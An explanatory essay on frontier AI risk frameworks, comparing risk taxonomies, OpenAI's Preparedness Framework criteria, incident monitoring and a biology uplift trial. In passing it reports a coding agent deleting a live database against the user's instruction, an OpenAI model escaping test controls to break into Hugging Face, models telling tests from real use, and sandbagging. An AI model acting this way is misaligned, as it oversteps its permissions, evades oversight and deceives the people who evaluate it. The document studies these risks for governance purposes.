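# Frontier AI risk frameworks that join present harms and longer-term risks: how they work and what critics say

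## What these frameworks are and why they join two kinds of risk

Frontier AI risk frameworks are laws, proposals and expert reports about the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They set out which dangers governments and developers should address, what duties follow, and who makes sure developers fulfill them. Most frameworks in circulation in 2026 cover both harms that people already suffer, such as fraud with cloned voices, and possible future harms that may be far larger, up to people losing control of AI systems altogether.

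The frameworks belong to a wider field, AI safety, which the UK government takes to mean preventing and reducing harm from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that researchers in the field still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Anyone who writes such a framework therefore has to give advice before these disagreements are resolved.

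### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the agents that run on them. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human involvement, using tools such as a web browser or a database.

Official definitions of frontier AI differ in which systems they include. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, counted only general-purpose models that matched or exceeded the best of the day. This excluded powerful specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also includes specialised models and groups of interacting agents and robots, and sets no minimum for model size or the computing power used in training. The models treated as frontier also change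 over time. In March 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples. By November 2026, the World Internet Conference was drawing its evidence from the documentation of Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6.

Observed harm is harm from AI that has already happened and someone can count or study. In one common kind, a caller with a synthetic voice poses as technical support and persuades a customer to pay a fee or install malware.

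A longer-term risk is a possible harm that has not yet occurred or that builds up slowly, so judging it takes some forecasting. For example, the World Internet Conference cites an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students, some of whom practised mathematics with an AI tutor that could give them the answers. These students did better in practice, but without the tutor they scored about 17% lower in the exam than students who had never used AI. The lower scores are an observed harm, while the possibility that a generation will leave school worse at mathematics is a longer-term risk that exam results so far cannot confirm or rule out.

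Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths, whether soon or in the distant future. Each framework sets its own threshold for how large the harm must be. The usual example is a person with modest laboratory training who makes a pathogen with a chatbot's help and starts an epidemic. Existential risk is narrower and covers only human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An epidemic that killed millions would be catastrophic, but it would be existential only if humanity never recovered. The World Internet Conference puts both under one heading, "Catastrophic and Existential Risks". The drawback is that a reader who accepts the evidence for catastrophic risk may seem to have accepted existential risk too.

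Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It is a way for harm to come about, and that harm could be of any size. In its 2023 paper, the UK government described two routes to it. People may hand over one decision after another, because the systems are cheaper or better, until taking the decisions back is no longer practical. Or AI systems may themselves act to increase their influence and reduce human control, though experts disagree sharply about this possibility. A small-scale version of the problem occurred in July 2025, when an agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live business database although the user had asked it to pause changes to the code. Unlike in the scenarios that worry researchers, people could still correct the system afterwards, and the platform added safeguards such as separating development databases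 from live ones.

### How the two concerns became rivals, and the case for joining them

The split between present and future concerns is older than ChatGPT. In their 2019 article *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh described two camps of researchers, one working on the near term and the other on the long term, that had little to do with each other. They thought this was a mistake, since how societies deal with today's systems affects how well they can deal with later ones.

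Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone went further in 2020, in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, by objecting to the labels themselves. They argued that the labels combine separate questions about how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain those effects are and how extreme. Employment illustrates the problem. The World Internet Conference cites a Bank of Korea study in which employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, with 268,000 of those jobs in industries highly exposed to AI. The study could not isolate AI's share in the fall. The technology is ordinary and the job losses are on record, but the cause is uncertain and the full effect may take decades to appear, so the issue doesn't fit clearly into either the near-term or the long-term category.

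The disagreement became a public quarrel in 2023. In May, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did many academic researchers. Critics replied that talk of extinction drew attention away from discrimination, fraud and bad working conditions, which were already hurting people.

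For its summit that autumn, the UK government produced a discussion paper that acknowledged both sides of this quarrel but was not adopted as policy. Many experts thought loss of control very unlikely, and some argued that focusing on it distracts from present harms; many others thought it a real possibility with permanent consequences. The paper put societal harms, misuse and loss of control side by side. After the summit, a House of Lords report called for more effort on AI's opportunities, including computing infrastructure, support for start-ups and skills, though its ten recommendations also dealt with AI's risks and regulatory oversight. ITPro covered the report's complaint about safety concerns under the headline *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'*.

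The best argument for joining the two concerns is that they share causes. Developers cannot fully express in code what they want a system to do, so they teach it indirectly and approximately. They cannot read a model's internal workings well enough to predict its behaviour. They also compete hard, and society bears much of the harm when something goes wrong. In 2023 the UK government listed all of these as conditions that could aggravate many risks. They apply to a biased recruitment tool as much as to a system that resists correction. The government also described discrimination by a model as a kind of alignment problem, meaning that the system behaves in ways its developers did not intend.

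The argument is limited, though, because problems with the same cause may need different remedies. A developer can reduce bias by choosing training data more carefully and checking the outputs for different groups of people, but nobody has shown that similar measures would restrain a highly capable system with aims of its own. Shared causes are therefore a good reason to build common institutions, such as testing bodies and channels for reporting incidents, but a weaker reason to use the same remedies.

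A second argument is about timing. Bommasani and colleagues use examples from the history of the internet to argue that early choices about design and governance become hard to undo. If they are right, a government that waits for large harms before it builds any institutions will have fewer options when those harms occur. Joining the two kinds of risk does not end the competition between them, however. The World Internet Conference concedes that governance resources and public attention are limited and that someone has to make trade-offs. A joint framework puts the competing concerns in one document, so both sides can at least see where they conflict.

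By late 2026 senior politicians were treating the two concerns as one subject. In a single session with a committee of MPs, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham discussed both a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and AI that might outpace human oversight, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The government was treating the attack as AI-enabled because of its speed and nature, but the investigation was still running and nobody had established who was responsible. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, called itself "highly uncertain" about the pace of AI progress.

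### The main frameworks

Governor Gavin Newsom requested the California Report in September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill. The report, delivered in June 2025, offers scholarly advice and does not argue for or against any particular bill. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, is binding state law and requires large developers to make disclosures.

A panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the International AI Safety Report 2026 in February 2026. The report aims to give governments a common account of the science. It has no legal force and recommends no particular policy.

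The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding law in every member state. It sets duties that rise with the level of risk and has separate rules for general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 accompanies those rules, and developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) proposes a US federal law and is not binding. OpenAI wants Congress to build on SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, focus on the most severe risks, and stop states from regulating those risks separately. Because OpenAI would be subject to this law, the limits it proposes on the government's powers deserve close reading. For example, it wants the government to test the most capable models before release, but not to approve or block them.

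The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published its report in November 2026. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh co-led the work. The report is meant to help governments, companies and researchers describe risks in the same terms and cooperate against them. It has no legal force and does not represent the position of any institution or country.

The UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs, identifies ten gaps in the country's safeguards. The government does not have to accept the committee's recommendations.

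All of these are policy frameworks, meaning proposals, laws or expert reports intended to guide public decisions about AI risk. They differ from company safety frameworks, in which a developer publishes its own rules on which capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it applies as a result. The best-known company frameworks are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is easy to confuse with its blueprint, which recommends what Congress should require of every large developer.

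The difference matters because a company can rewrite its own rules and usually judges for itself whether it has kept them. Developers told the UK committee that they would not release unsafe models. But according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee also heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether their systems meet them. Policy frameworks increasingly try to use company frameworks. OpenAI's blueprint would require developers to publish such documents and pay an independent auditor to check each year that they follow them.

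### From a list of risks to enforcement

A complete framework covers seven tasks: sorting risks, weighing evidence, handling disagreement among experts, setting priorities, triggering safeguards, gathering information and enforcing the rules. Doing one badly undermines those that follow. For example, a regulator with strong powers but no information will not know when to use those powers.

A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help a security team repair them or help a criminal break in.

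1. Sort the risks. An attack on a hospital's network is both a misuse of AI and a danger to a critical system, and the World Internet Conference accepts that a single incident often belongs under several headings.
2. Weigh the evidence. Models have carried out attacks of many steps on their own in practice networks without active defences, but cannot yet complete a whole attack against a well-defended target, so the tests give more cause for alarm about neglected systems than about well-guarded ones.
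3. Handle disagreement. Experts who accept those results can still differ over whether attackers or defenders gain more; the UK government called the balance uncertain in 2023 and thought that defence might lag in the short term.
4. Set priorities. The World Internet Conference compares situations by urgency and by potential consequences, which would put a flood of small intrusions under rapid response and an ability to shut down a power grid under testing before release.
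5. Trigger safeguards. The developer measures the model against a capability threshold, a level of ability at which stronger safeguards become due, and might then offer the full version only to security teams that it has vetted.
6. Gather information. Developers and victims report attacks, and operators find out which of their systems contain the flaw, because, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out, discovering a weakness protects a service only if someone can identify the affected systems and deploy a fix.
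7. Enforce. Under the committee's proposals, as the Society for Computers & Law reports them, a new regulator could delay or prohibit the model's deployment, or suspend the service, if the developer could not control the risk.

That last power works best on a model that stays on its developer's own computers. If the developer has released the weights (the model's numerical parameters), anyone can download and run the model. A regulator can still punish the developer but has no reliable way to recall the downloaded copies.

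## How the risks are sorted and which ones are left out

A risk taxonomy is the list of categories into which a framework sorts risks. Engineers write tests for these categories, legislators attach legal duties to them, and managers assign them staff and money. A danger that fits no category may get none of these, even if it is well known.

Some frameworks do not list types of risk. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology describes what makes an AI system trustworthy but prescribes no specific types of risk, as Chin (2025) points out in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*. Each organisation that follows the guidance has to draw up its own list.

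### Four taxonomies compared

Chin lists the risks named in the EU code of practice, and the World Internet Conference summarises the international and Chinese schemes alongside its own.

| Taxonomy | Basis for sorting | Categories | What a category leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Internet Conference report (November 2026) | Impact | Misuse and crime; information integrity; critical systems; social cognition and structure; catastrophic and existential risks | Advice on priorities |
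| International AI Safety Report (February 2026) | Source and impact | Malicious use; system malfunctions; systemic risks | A shared account of the science |
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | Four named risks, plus traits for finding others | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Duties for developers that sign |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Where the risk arises | Endogenous, application and derivative risks | Guidance, with a separate part on agents |

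The Chinese scheme groups risks by where they arise, starting with the technology and moving outwards. Endogenous risks arise inside the technology, for example from flawed training data. Application risks arise when people use it, and derivative risks are the knock-on effects on society. The earlier version that Chin described had no derivative group, which now gives slow social effects their own category.

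The International AI Safety Report and EU law use "systemic" differently, so two governments could both promise to address systemic risks and have different dangers in mind. The report uses the word for effects that spread through a whole society, such as changes in the labour market, while EU law uses it for the most serious risks from the most capable models. A chatbot that helps a terrorist build a weapon is therefore a systemic risk under the EU code but a case of malicious use in the international report.

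Whether a framework sorts risks by source or by impact can also change who has to deal with an event. In 2026 an OpenAI model under test got around its controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A framework that sorts by source would class this as a malfunction for the developer's engineers to fix, since the model went beyond the limits of the test. One that sorts by impact would class it as a cyberattack on a company, which is work for security agencies. The World Internet Conference cites it under catastrophic and existential risks, because it bears on whether people can keep such systems within limits. That choice is defensible, although it puts a break-in of fairly ordinary size under the report's gravest heading.

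Unlike the other three, the EU code requires developers that sign it to look for systemic risks beyond the four it names. According to Chin, they consider whether a risk is specific to advanced capabilities, has a significant impact, moves fast, compounds or cascades, is hard to reverse, or has an asymmetric impact, meaning that a few people or events could do outsized harm. Because compounding is one of these traits, a harm that builds up slowly could be included.

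Broad taxonomies can include almost any risk. The World Internet Conference classifies voice-cloning fraud under misuse and crime, citing campaigns recorded by the FBI since April 2025 in which attackers imitate the voices of senior US officials to obtain money, information or access to accounts. It classifies emotional dependence on chatbots under social cognition and structure. The EU code names neither risk, and company safety frameworks are narrower still.

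### OpenAI's five criteria

The large developers have settled on similar short lists of risks. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), every member covers at least two of three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; advanced cyberattacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour by AI.

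OpenAI is unusually explicit about how it chooses which risks to cover. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals only with "severe harm", meaning an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. That financial threshold is higher than the one in the UK's National Risk Register, which the Frontier Model Forum cites for comparison. The register classes an event as catastrophic if it causes tens of billions of pounds in damage or more than 1,000 deaths.

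OpenAI gives a capability the status of a "tracked category", with tests at each major release and safeguards prepared in advance, if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: it can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: some plausible course of events would reach the level of harm just described.
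4. Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools of about 2021. Scale, cost and the kind of attacker all count as part of the outcome.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the severe harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

The three capabilities that pass are help with biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Self-improvement means speeding up AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable.

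OpenAI also has a lower tier of five "research categories", which it studies but doesn't yet track in the same way. They are sandbagging (performing differently in a safety test than in real use), acting for long periods without human direction, surviving and replicating independently, undermining safeguards, and helping with nuclear or radiological weapons. Much of what researchers mean by loss of control is in this tier. OpenAI says the threat models for long-range autonomy and self-replication are not mature enough, and that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The criteria therefore keep some very large possible harms out of the tracked categories, as well as smaller present ones.

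### Three cases

OpenAI names biological weapons as a tracked risk. It does not apply the criteria to voice-cloning fraud or emotional dependence, so the entries for those two are inferences from its wording.

| Criterion | Biological-weapons capability | Voice-cloning fraud | Emotional dependence on chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes, it already happens | Yes |
| Measurable | Yes | Probably | Only in part |
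| Severe | Yes | No, for any single fraud | Unclear |
| Net new | Yes, for novices | Disputable | Probably |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Often | No |

Whether the biological risk counts as net new depends on who the attacker is. State laboratories could make known pathogens long before chatbots existed, so the risk would have failed the net-new test if OpenAI had considered only the weapon. OpenAI is concerned about novices with basic technical training, who could not have made these pathogens with the tools of 2021. The risk can be measured because specialists have divided the work into five stages, from the idea and acquiring materials through to release, and can test how much a model helps at each stage, including with problems in the laboratory.

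The severity criterion excludes voice-cloning fraud because no single fraud causes losses anywhere near hundreds of billions of dollars. One could add up every such fraud over several years and argue about the total, but OpenAI does not specify a period or explain whether separate incidents count together. Whether harms of this type qualify as severe depends on those choices. The fourth criterion is arguable either way, since criminals impersonated people by telephone well before 2021, but cloning has made this cheaper and easier to do in bulk, and OpenAI counts cost and scale. The fifth does not clearly rule fraud out, because a victim loses the money at once and may never recover it.

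Emotional dependence does not meet the fifth criterion, that a harm be immediate or beyond remedy. It develops over months of conversation, and a developer that notices it can change how the chatbot responds. Even if dependence contributed to many deaths, they would occur one by one over a long time. Dependence is also hard to measure, because developers cannot test before release how a year of nightly conversations affects a lonely user. OpenAI studies how its models affect emotional well-being, but outside this framework.

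These criteria come from version 2 of the framework, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI has since announced a rewrite, which Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* describes stronger monitoring and earlier safeguards during development, and mentions no change to the five criteria. OpenAI was still applying version 2 on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached the framework's highest capability threshold for cybersecurity and linked to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the 2025 page that introduced version 2. No news outlet appears to have reported a finished replacement by 1 December 2026, so version 2 is probably still in force.

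### How persuasion lost its category and got one back

Persuasion is the clearest case of a risk that a company tracked and later dropped. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked the danger that models could change people's beliefs, and graded it from low to critical like the other categories. OpenAI removed the category in the 2025 version, saying that persuasion did not fit the criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as standards for recording where content came from. It said that in the meantime it would rely on its ban on using its products to manipulate political views, and on investigations of misuse.

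Andrew Maynard, who studies risk and innovation, calls a danger in this position an "orphan risk". He develops the idea in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, a July 2026 preprint that he also posted on his newsletter, Future of Being Human. He accepts that OpenAI's other measures against persuasion were real but objects that they were discretionary. The company had published no thresholds for them, had not committed in advance to any response, and gave outsiders no series of dated versions in which to follow its thinking.

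The risk returned under a narrower name in May 2026, when OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* included sections on both harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company wrote this second document to show how its practices fit California's law and the EU code, but OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. Maynard sees little evidence that manipulation had become more likely in the intervening year. In his view, the difference was that regulators now influenced the list. He uses the term "safety differential" for the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those regulators select for it.

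His wider claim comes from comparing documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He identifies four filters that decide which risks stay in a company's framework: whether the company can measure them, whether they are severe enough, whether anyone can audit the work, and how much addressing them would disadvantage the company against competitors. OpenAI states the severity and measurement filters openly. The competitive filter is harder to establish from published documents, since a company is unlikely to write that it dropped a risk because rivals had done so.

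The persuasion episode is stronger evidence for Maynard's main point than for the cost filter. A company did name a risk again once it was legally expected to. It is less certain how much work followed, because Maynard reports that OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and less developed than the rest. Maynard rewrote the paper from a version he had produced with Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, one of the four companies under study.

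OpenAI never specified which criterion persuasion failed. The blogger TheZvi could find only one technical explanation, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, which Meta had proposed first. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* he partly defends the requirement, because he thinks being able to deal with a harm after it starts is a good reason to leave it out. But he argues that persuasion may be an exception, because people whom a system had persuaded would no longer want to undo the effect. This is a fair objection to how OpenAI applied its test. Persuasion that strong would be irremediable in OpenAI's own sense, though the criteria alone cannot confirm that a system could achieve it.

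TheZvi also objects that the framework covers only specific threats that somebody has already named. This complaint applies well beyond OpenAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks; they kept to set categories such as cyberattacks and weapons. The median score for identifying risks of all kinds was 16%. The benchmark is demanding for such a young field, and it covers only written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. Even so, a regulator would struggle to confirm that a company had searched for new dangers if nothing about the search was written down.

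### Small harms that accumulate

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh challenges any list that separates small present harms from large later ones by distinguishing two types of existential risk from AI. A decisive risk is a sudden catastrophe, such as a takeover by a system far more capable than people. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller disruptions that weaken institutions and worsen one another, until a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes a collapse.

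Suppose that cloned voices make people distrust telephone calls, fabricated videos make them distrust the news, and automation puts many of them out of work. None of these harms is existential, but a government that then had to organise an evacuation or a vaccination campaign might find that too few people believed it. Chin gives a similar but shorter chain, in which AI causes mass unemployment and the unemployment leads to political instability, and says researchers often neglect such second-order effects. He also treats gradual loss of control as a catastrophic risk separate from sudden loss of control.

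On this account, OpenAI's criteria would exclude each harm in the chain when assessed separately. Fraud is too small, job losses are too slow, and no single model release causes the combination. A severity cut-off for each type of harm works well only if the harms are independent.

Accumulation is a weak basis for a list, though. Almost any harm could contribute to some eventual collapse, so the idea gives a regulator no rule for leaving anything out. It is also hard to test, because societies repair themselves between shocks. After a wave of fraud, for example, banks tighten their checks and people learn to call back before they send money. To treat fraud as part of an existential risk, someone would have to show that damage builds up faster than this repair. Kasirzadeh's distinction doesn't give a developer anything to measure in the weeks before a release, but it does give a good reason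 to track several harms together over the years, which is close to the long-term monitoring that the World Internet Conference recommends for gradual effects.

### Military uses

A framework's scope can exclude a risk regardless of how much harm it could cause. The World Internet Conference leaves out military applications of frontier AI "in keeping with its research focus", although it acknowledges that they bring a range of risks and are an important part of the subject. Its comparison of 24 countries' preparedness covers only civilian governance.

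Excluding military uses fits poorly with the report's own taxonomy. Its definition of catastrophic and existential risks includes cases in which AI affects strategic security, and armed forces are an obvious source of such cases. An AI system that misreads radar data and hastens a decision to fire could do more damage than most of the report's civilian examples, yet it would fall outside the analysis, and a minister who used the five areas as a complete checklist would miss it.

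There is a practical case for the exclusion, because the report relies on public information and military programmes disclose little. OpenAI met a similar obstacle with nuclear weapons, but it kept them in its lower tier with a note that it would consult the US government, which showed that the work was unfinished. The World Internet Conference states the exclusion in its section on scope but doesn't mention it again in any of the five areas.

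### The case for a short list

Developers reply to most of these criticisms that a narrow list makes serious testing feasible. For each category it tracks, OpenAI first describes how the harm could come about and sets capability thresholds. It then tests a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, using its most capable settings and the best available tools, since a determined attacker would look for the same advantages. If the results are unclear, it may bring in outside experts or commission laboratory studies. Safeguards also require computing power. According to Constantin, the monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 adds an overhead of about 20%. The same effort spread over thirty categories would produce much shallower tests.

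The Frontier Model Forum adds that these frameworks supplement the policies many developers have for a broad range of other risks, and that these developers reserve the special procedures for dangers that ordinary risk management may not catch in time. It also notes that governments generally agree that weapons of mass destruction are a grave threat, while views of some other AI risks vary by culture. The Forum is made up of the companies concerned, so it has an interest in presenting their choices as reasonable, but its point about resources would be valid regardless of who made it.

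The argument holds for tests before release, but it is less convincing as a reason to let each company choose both the criteria and the cases. The measurability criterion can reinforce itself, because a risk without a good test stays off the list, so nobody funds a better test. OpenAI's research categories are a sensible response, since they exist to develop missing methods. Yet when OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, it did not move it to those categories, although it had spent more than a year grading that risk.

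The EU code suggests that a list can be somewhat longer, and open to additions, without becoming unmanageable. But adding voice-cloning fraud and emotional dependence to a developer's list of catastrophic risks would achieve little. Banks and telephone companies see the fraud as it happens and can block payments or calls. Researchers need to follow users for a year or more, with access to the developer's data, to find out how chatbots affect lonely people.

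## What counts as evidence of a risk

A study that followed lonely chatbot users for a year would give good evidence about dependence, but developers would probably have replaced the chatbot before the results came out. Every framework faces a similar problem, because evidence about AI's effects takes time to collect and the models keep changing.

The World Internet Conference uses three kinds of evidence: records of incidents to show harm that has already happened, tests of models to show dangerous capabilities, and the judgement of experts and institutions for long-term and high-impact risks. People often use one kind where they need another. For example, they can't learn from a rising count of incidents what the next model will be able to do.

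### Counting incidents

The World Internet Conference takes its incident figures from a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. The monitor held about 2,700 records for 2024, about 4,600 for 2025 and more than 4,600 for January to August 2026. The monthly average was about 225 in 2024, about 380 in 2025 and at least 575 in those eight months of 2026.

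Harm from AI may not have grown at the same rate, because the OECD counts only events that reached the news. It has no full count of cases and no count of the people or uses exposed to the risk, so it cannot calculate an incidence rate, such as cloned-voice frauds per 100,000 telephone calls.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor counts incidents and hazards from news reports. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories, check each article in the same way, and merge similar events.

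The 4,600 records are not all cases of harm, because they include both incidents, which involve actual harm, and hazards, which could plausibly have led to harm. The system collects articles for four days after an event, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event, so a long-running story may be counted more than once. The OECD switched to its present method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older records since, which makes comparisons with 2024 less reliable. It does not independently verify the articles.

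Missing cases are probably a bigger problem than double counting. The OECD writes in *AI Incidents* that incidents covered in the media and academic publications are likely to be only a small subset, since many others never become public. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such reports, news outlets have political biases and possible conflicts of interest, and also have to consider what interests their readers. News records are therefore weakest for slow and private harms. A cloned voice of a politician is an obvious story, but a teenager gradually ceasing to see friends is unlikely to be reported unless something terrible follows.

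An OECD presentation on its incident monitor allowed for growing attention to AI by comparing incidents with all AI-related news events. It found that incidents had risen in number but remained a stable share of the total. This is a good reason to distrust the raw figures as a measure of growing danger, but it is poor evidence that harm is steady. News about AI may be growing because more people use it, in which case many more people could be hurt even though the share is stable.

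The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the records into 14 themes, some with a growing share of the coverage and others with a shrinking share. A theme's share can shrink even if the harm has not become rarer, because other themes have grown faster or because editors no longer consider the harm new.

The World Internet Conference warns in a footnote that growth in records is not growth in actual incidence. But its summary of severity for misuse and crime includes the phrase "incident numbers continue to rise rapidly". A minister who read only the summary would mistake growth in records for growth in actual incidence.

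Incident records are much better at showing that a type of harm occurs and how it comes about. One well-documented fraud with a cloned voice proves that such frauds are possible. Consistent labels may also let researchers find patterns. According to TIME, Simon Mylius, an affiliate researcher at MIT FutureTech, and his colleagues have built a tool that classifies incidents by type of harm and severity, although nobody has fully validated it. Mylius is also working on a framework that borrows from disease surveillance, which has a similar problem because doctors see only some of the people who fall ill. Mandatory reporting would supply some of the incidents that journalists miss.

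### Testing models and the people who use them

Tests can provide evidence before any harm occurs. The cheapest are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and their results in biology look alarming. Bommasani and colleagues reported in the California Report that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. But making a pathogen takes more than answering questions, because it also involves keeping cells alive, avoiding contamination and noticing when something has gone wrong.

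Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with that practical work. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that together resemble producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

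The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI reducing a beginner's chance of success to about a quarter of what it would be without AI, and with AI more than doubling it. With two more successes, the AI group would have had the higher success rate.

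This result is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The AI group did somewhat better on other measures. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored across four tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance. Even so,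 the upper end of the range makes a tenfold average improvement from these models very unlikely under the trial's conditions.

The participants' experience helps explain why benchmark scores did not carry over to practice. The models often gave wrong answers in the molecular cloning task, and beginners may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask a good follow-up question. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

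Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use the term "evaluation gap" to mean that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in the real world. In the biology trial, the benchmarks overstated the practical help. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests could also miss a dangerous capability.

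The trial may overstate or understate the risk. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain their own materials, which made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. But they had only four hours of training in how to use AI, and a determined attacker might practise for much longer. Hong and colleagues advise against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the companies that made the models, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Funders had no authority over the design, and the advance registration and blind assessment left less room for influence.

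### What expert judgement adds

Experts are useful where there are no incidents to count and no good experiments to run. They can describe how a capability might lead to harm, judge whether a laboratory finding would apply outside the lab, and suggest what to test next. The World Internet Conference relies mainly on expert assessments and capability tests for catastrophic and existential risks.

Experts' forecasts also need testing, and the biology trial offers a rare chance to do that. In a companion study, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. They overestimated how well beginners would do and, going by the observed rates, how much AI would help them. The trial had only nine successes, so this is modest evidence against the forecasters' accuracy, but a regulator relying on the forecast alone would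 have expected AI to more than double the success rate. Experts' survey answers about extinction are much harder to check this way.

### The evidence dilemma and the cost of delay

AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence of their effects on society emerges slowly. Bengio and colleagues call the problem this creates for governments the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

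The dilemma is worse for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence robust for harms from AI-generated media, for instance, whereas the evidence for risks from future capabilities comes from modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. A government deciding whether to help banks prevent AI-assisted fraud already knows that such fraud exists.

A rough calculation shows how much delay can matter. The biology trial ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, almost six months later. Suppose the length of task an AI agent can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, doubles every four months. Over *t* months, that length grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/4), which is about 2.8 for six months. If an agent could complete a one-hour task when the trial ended, its successor could complete a task of nearly three hours when the paper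 appeared. By November 2026, fifteen months after the trial, the factor would be about 13.

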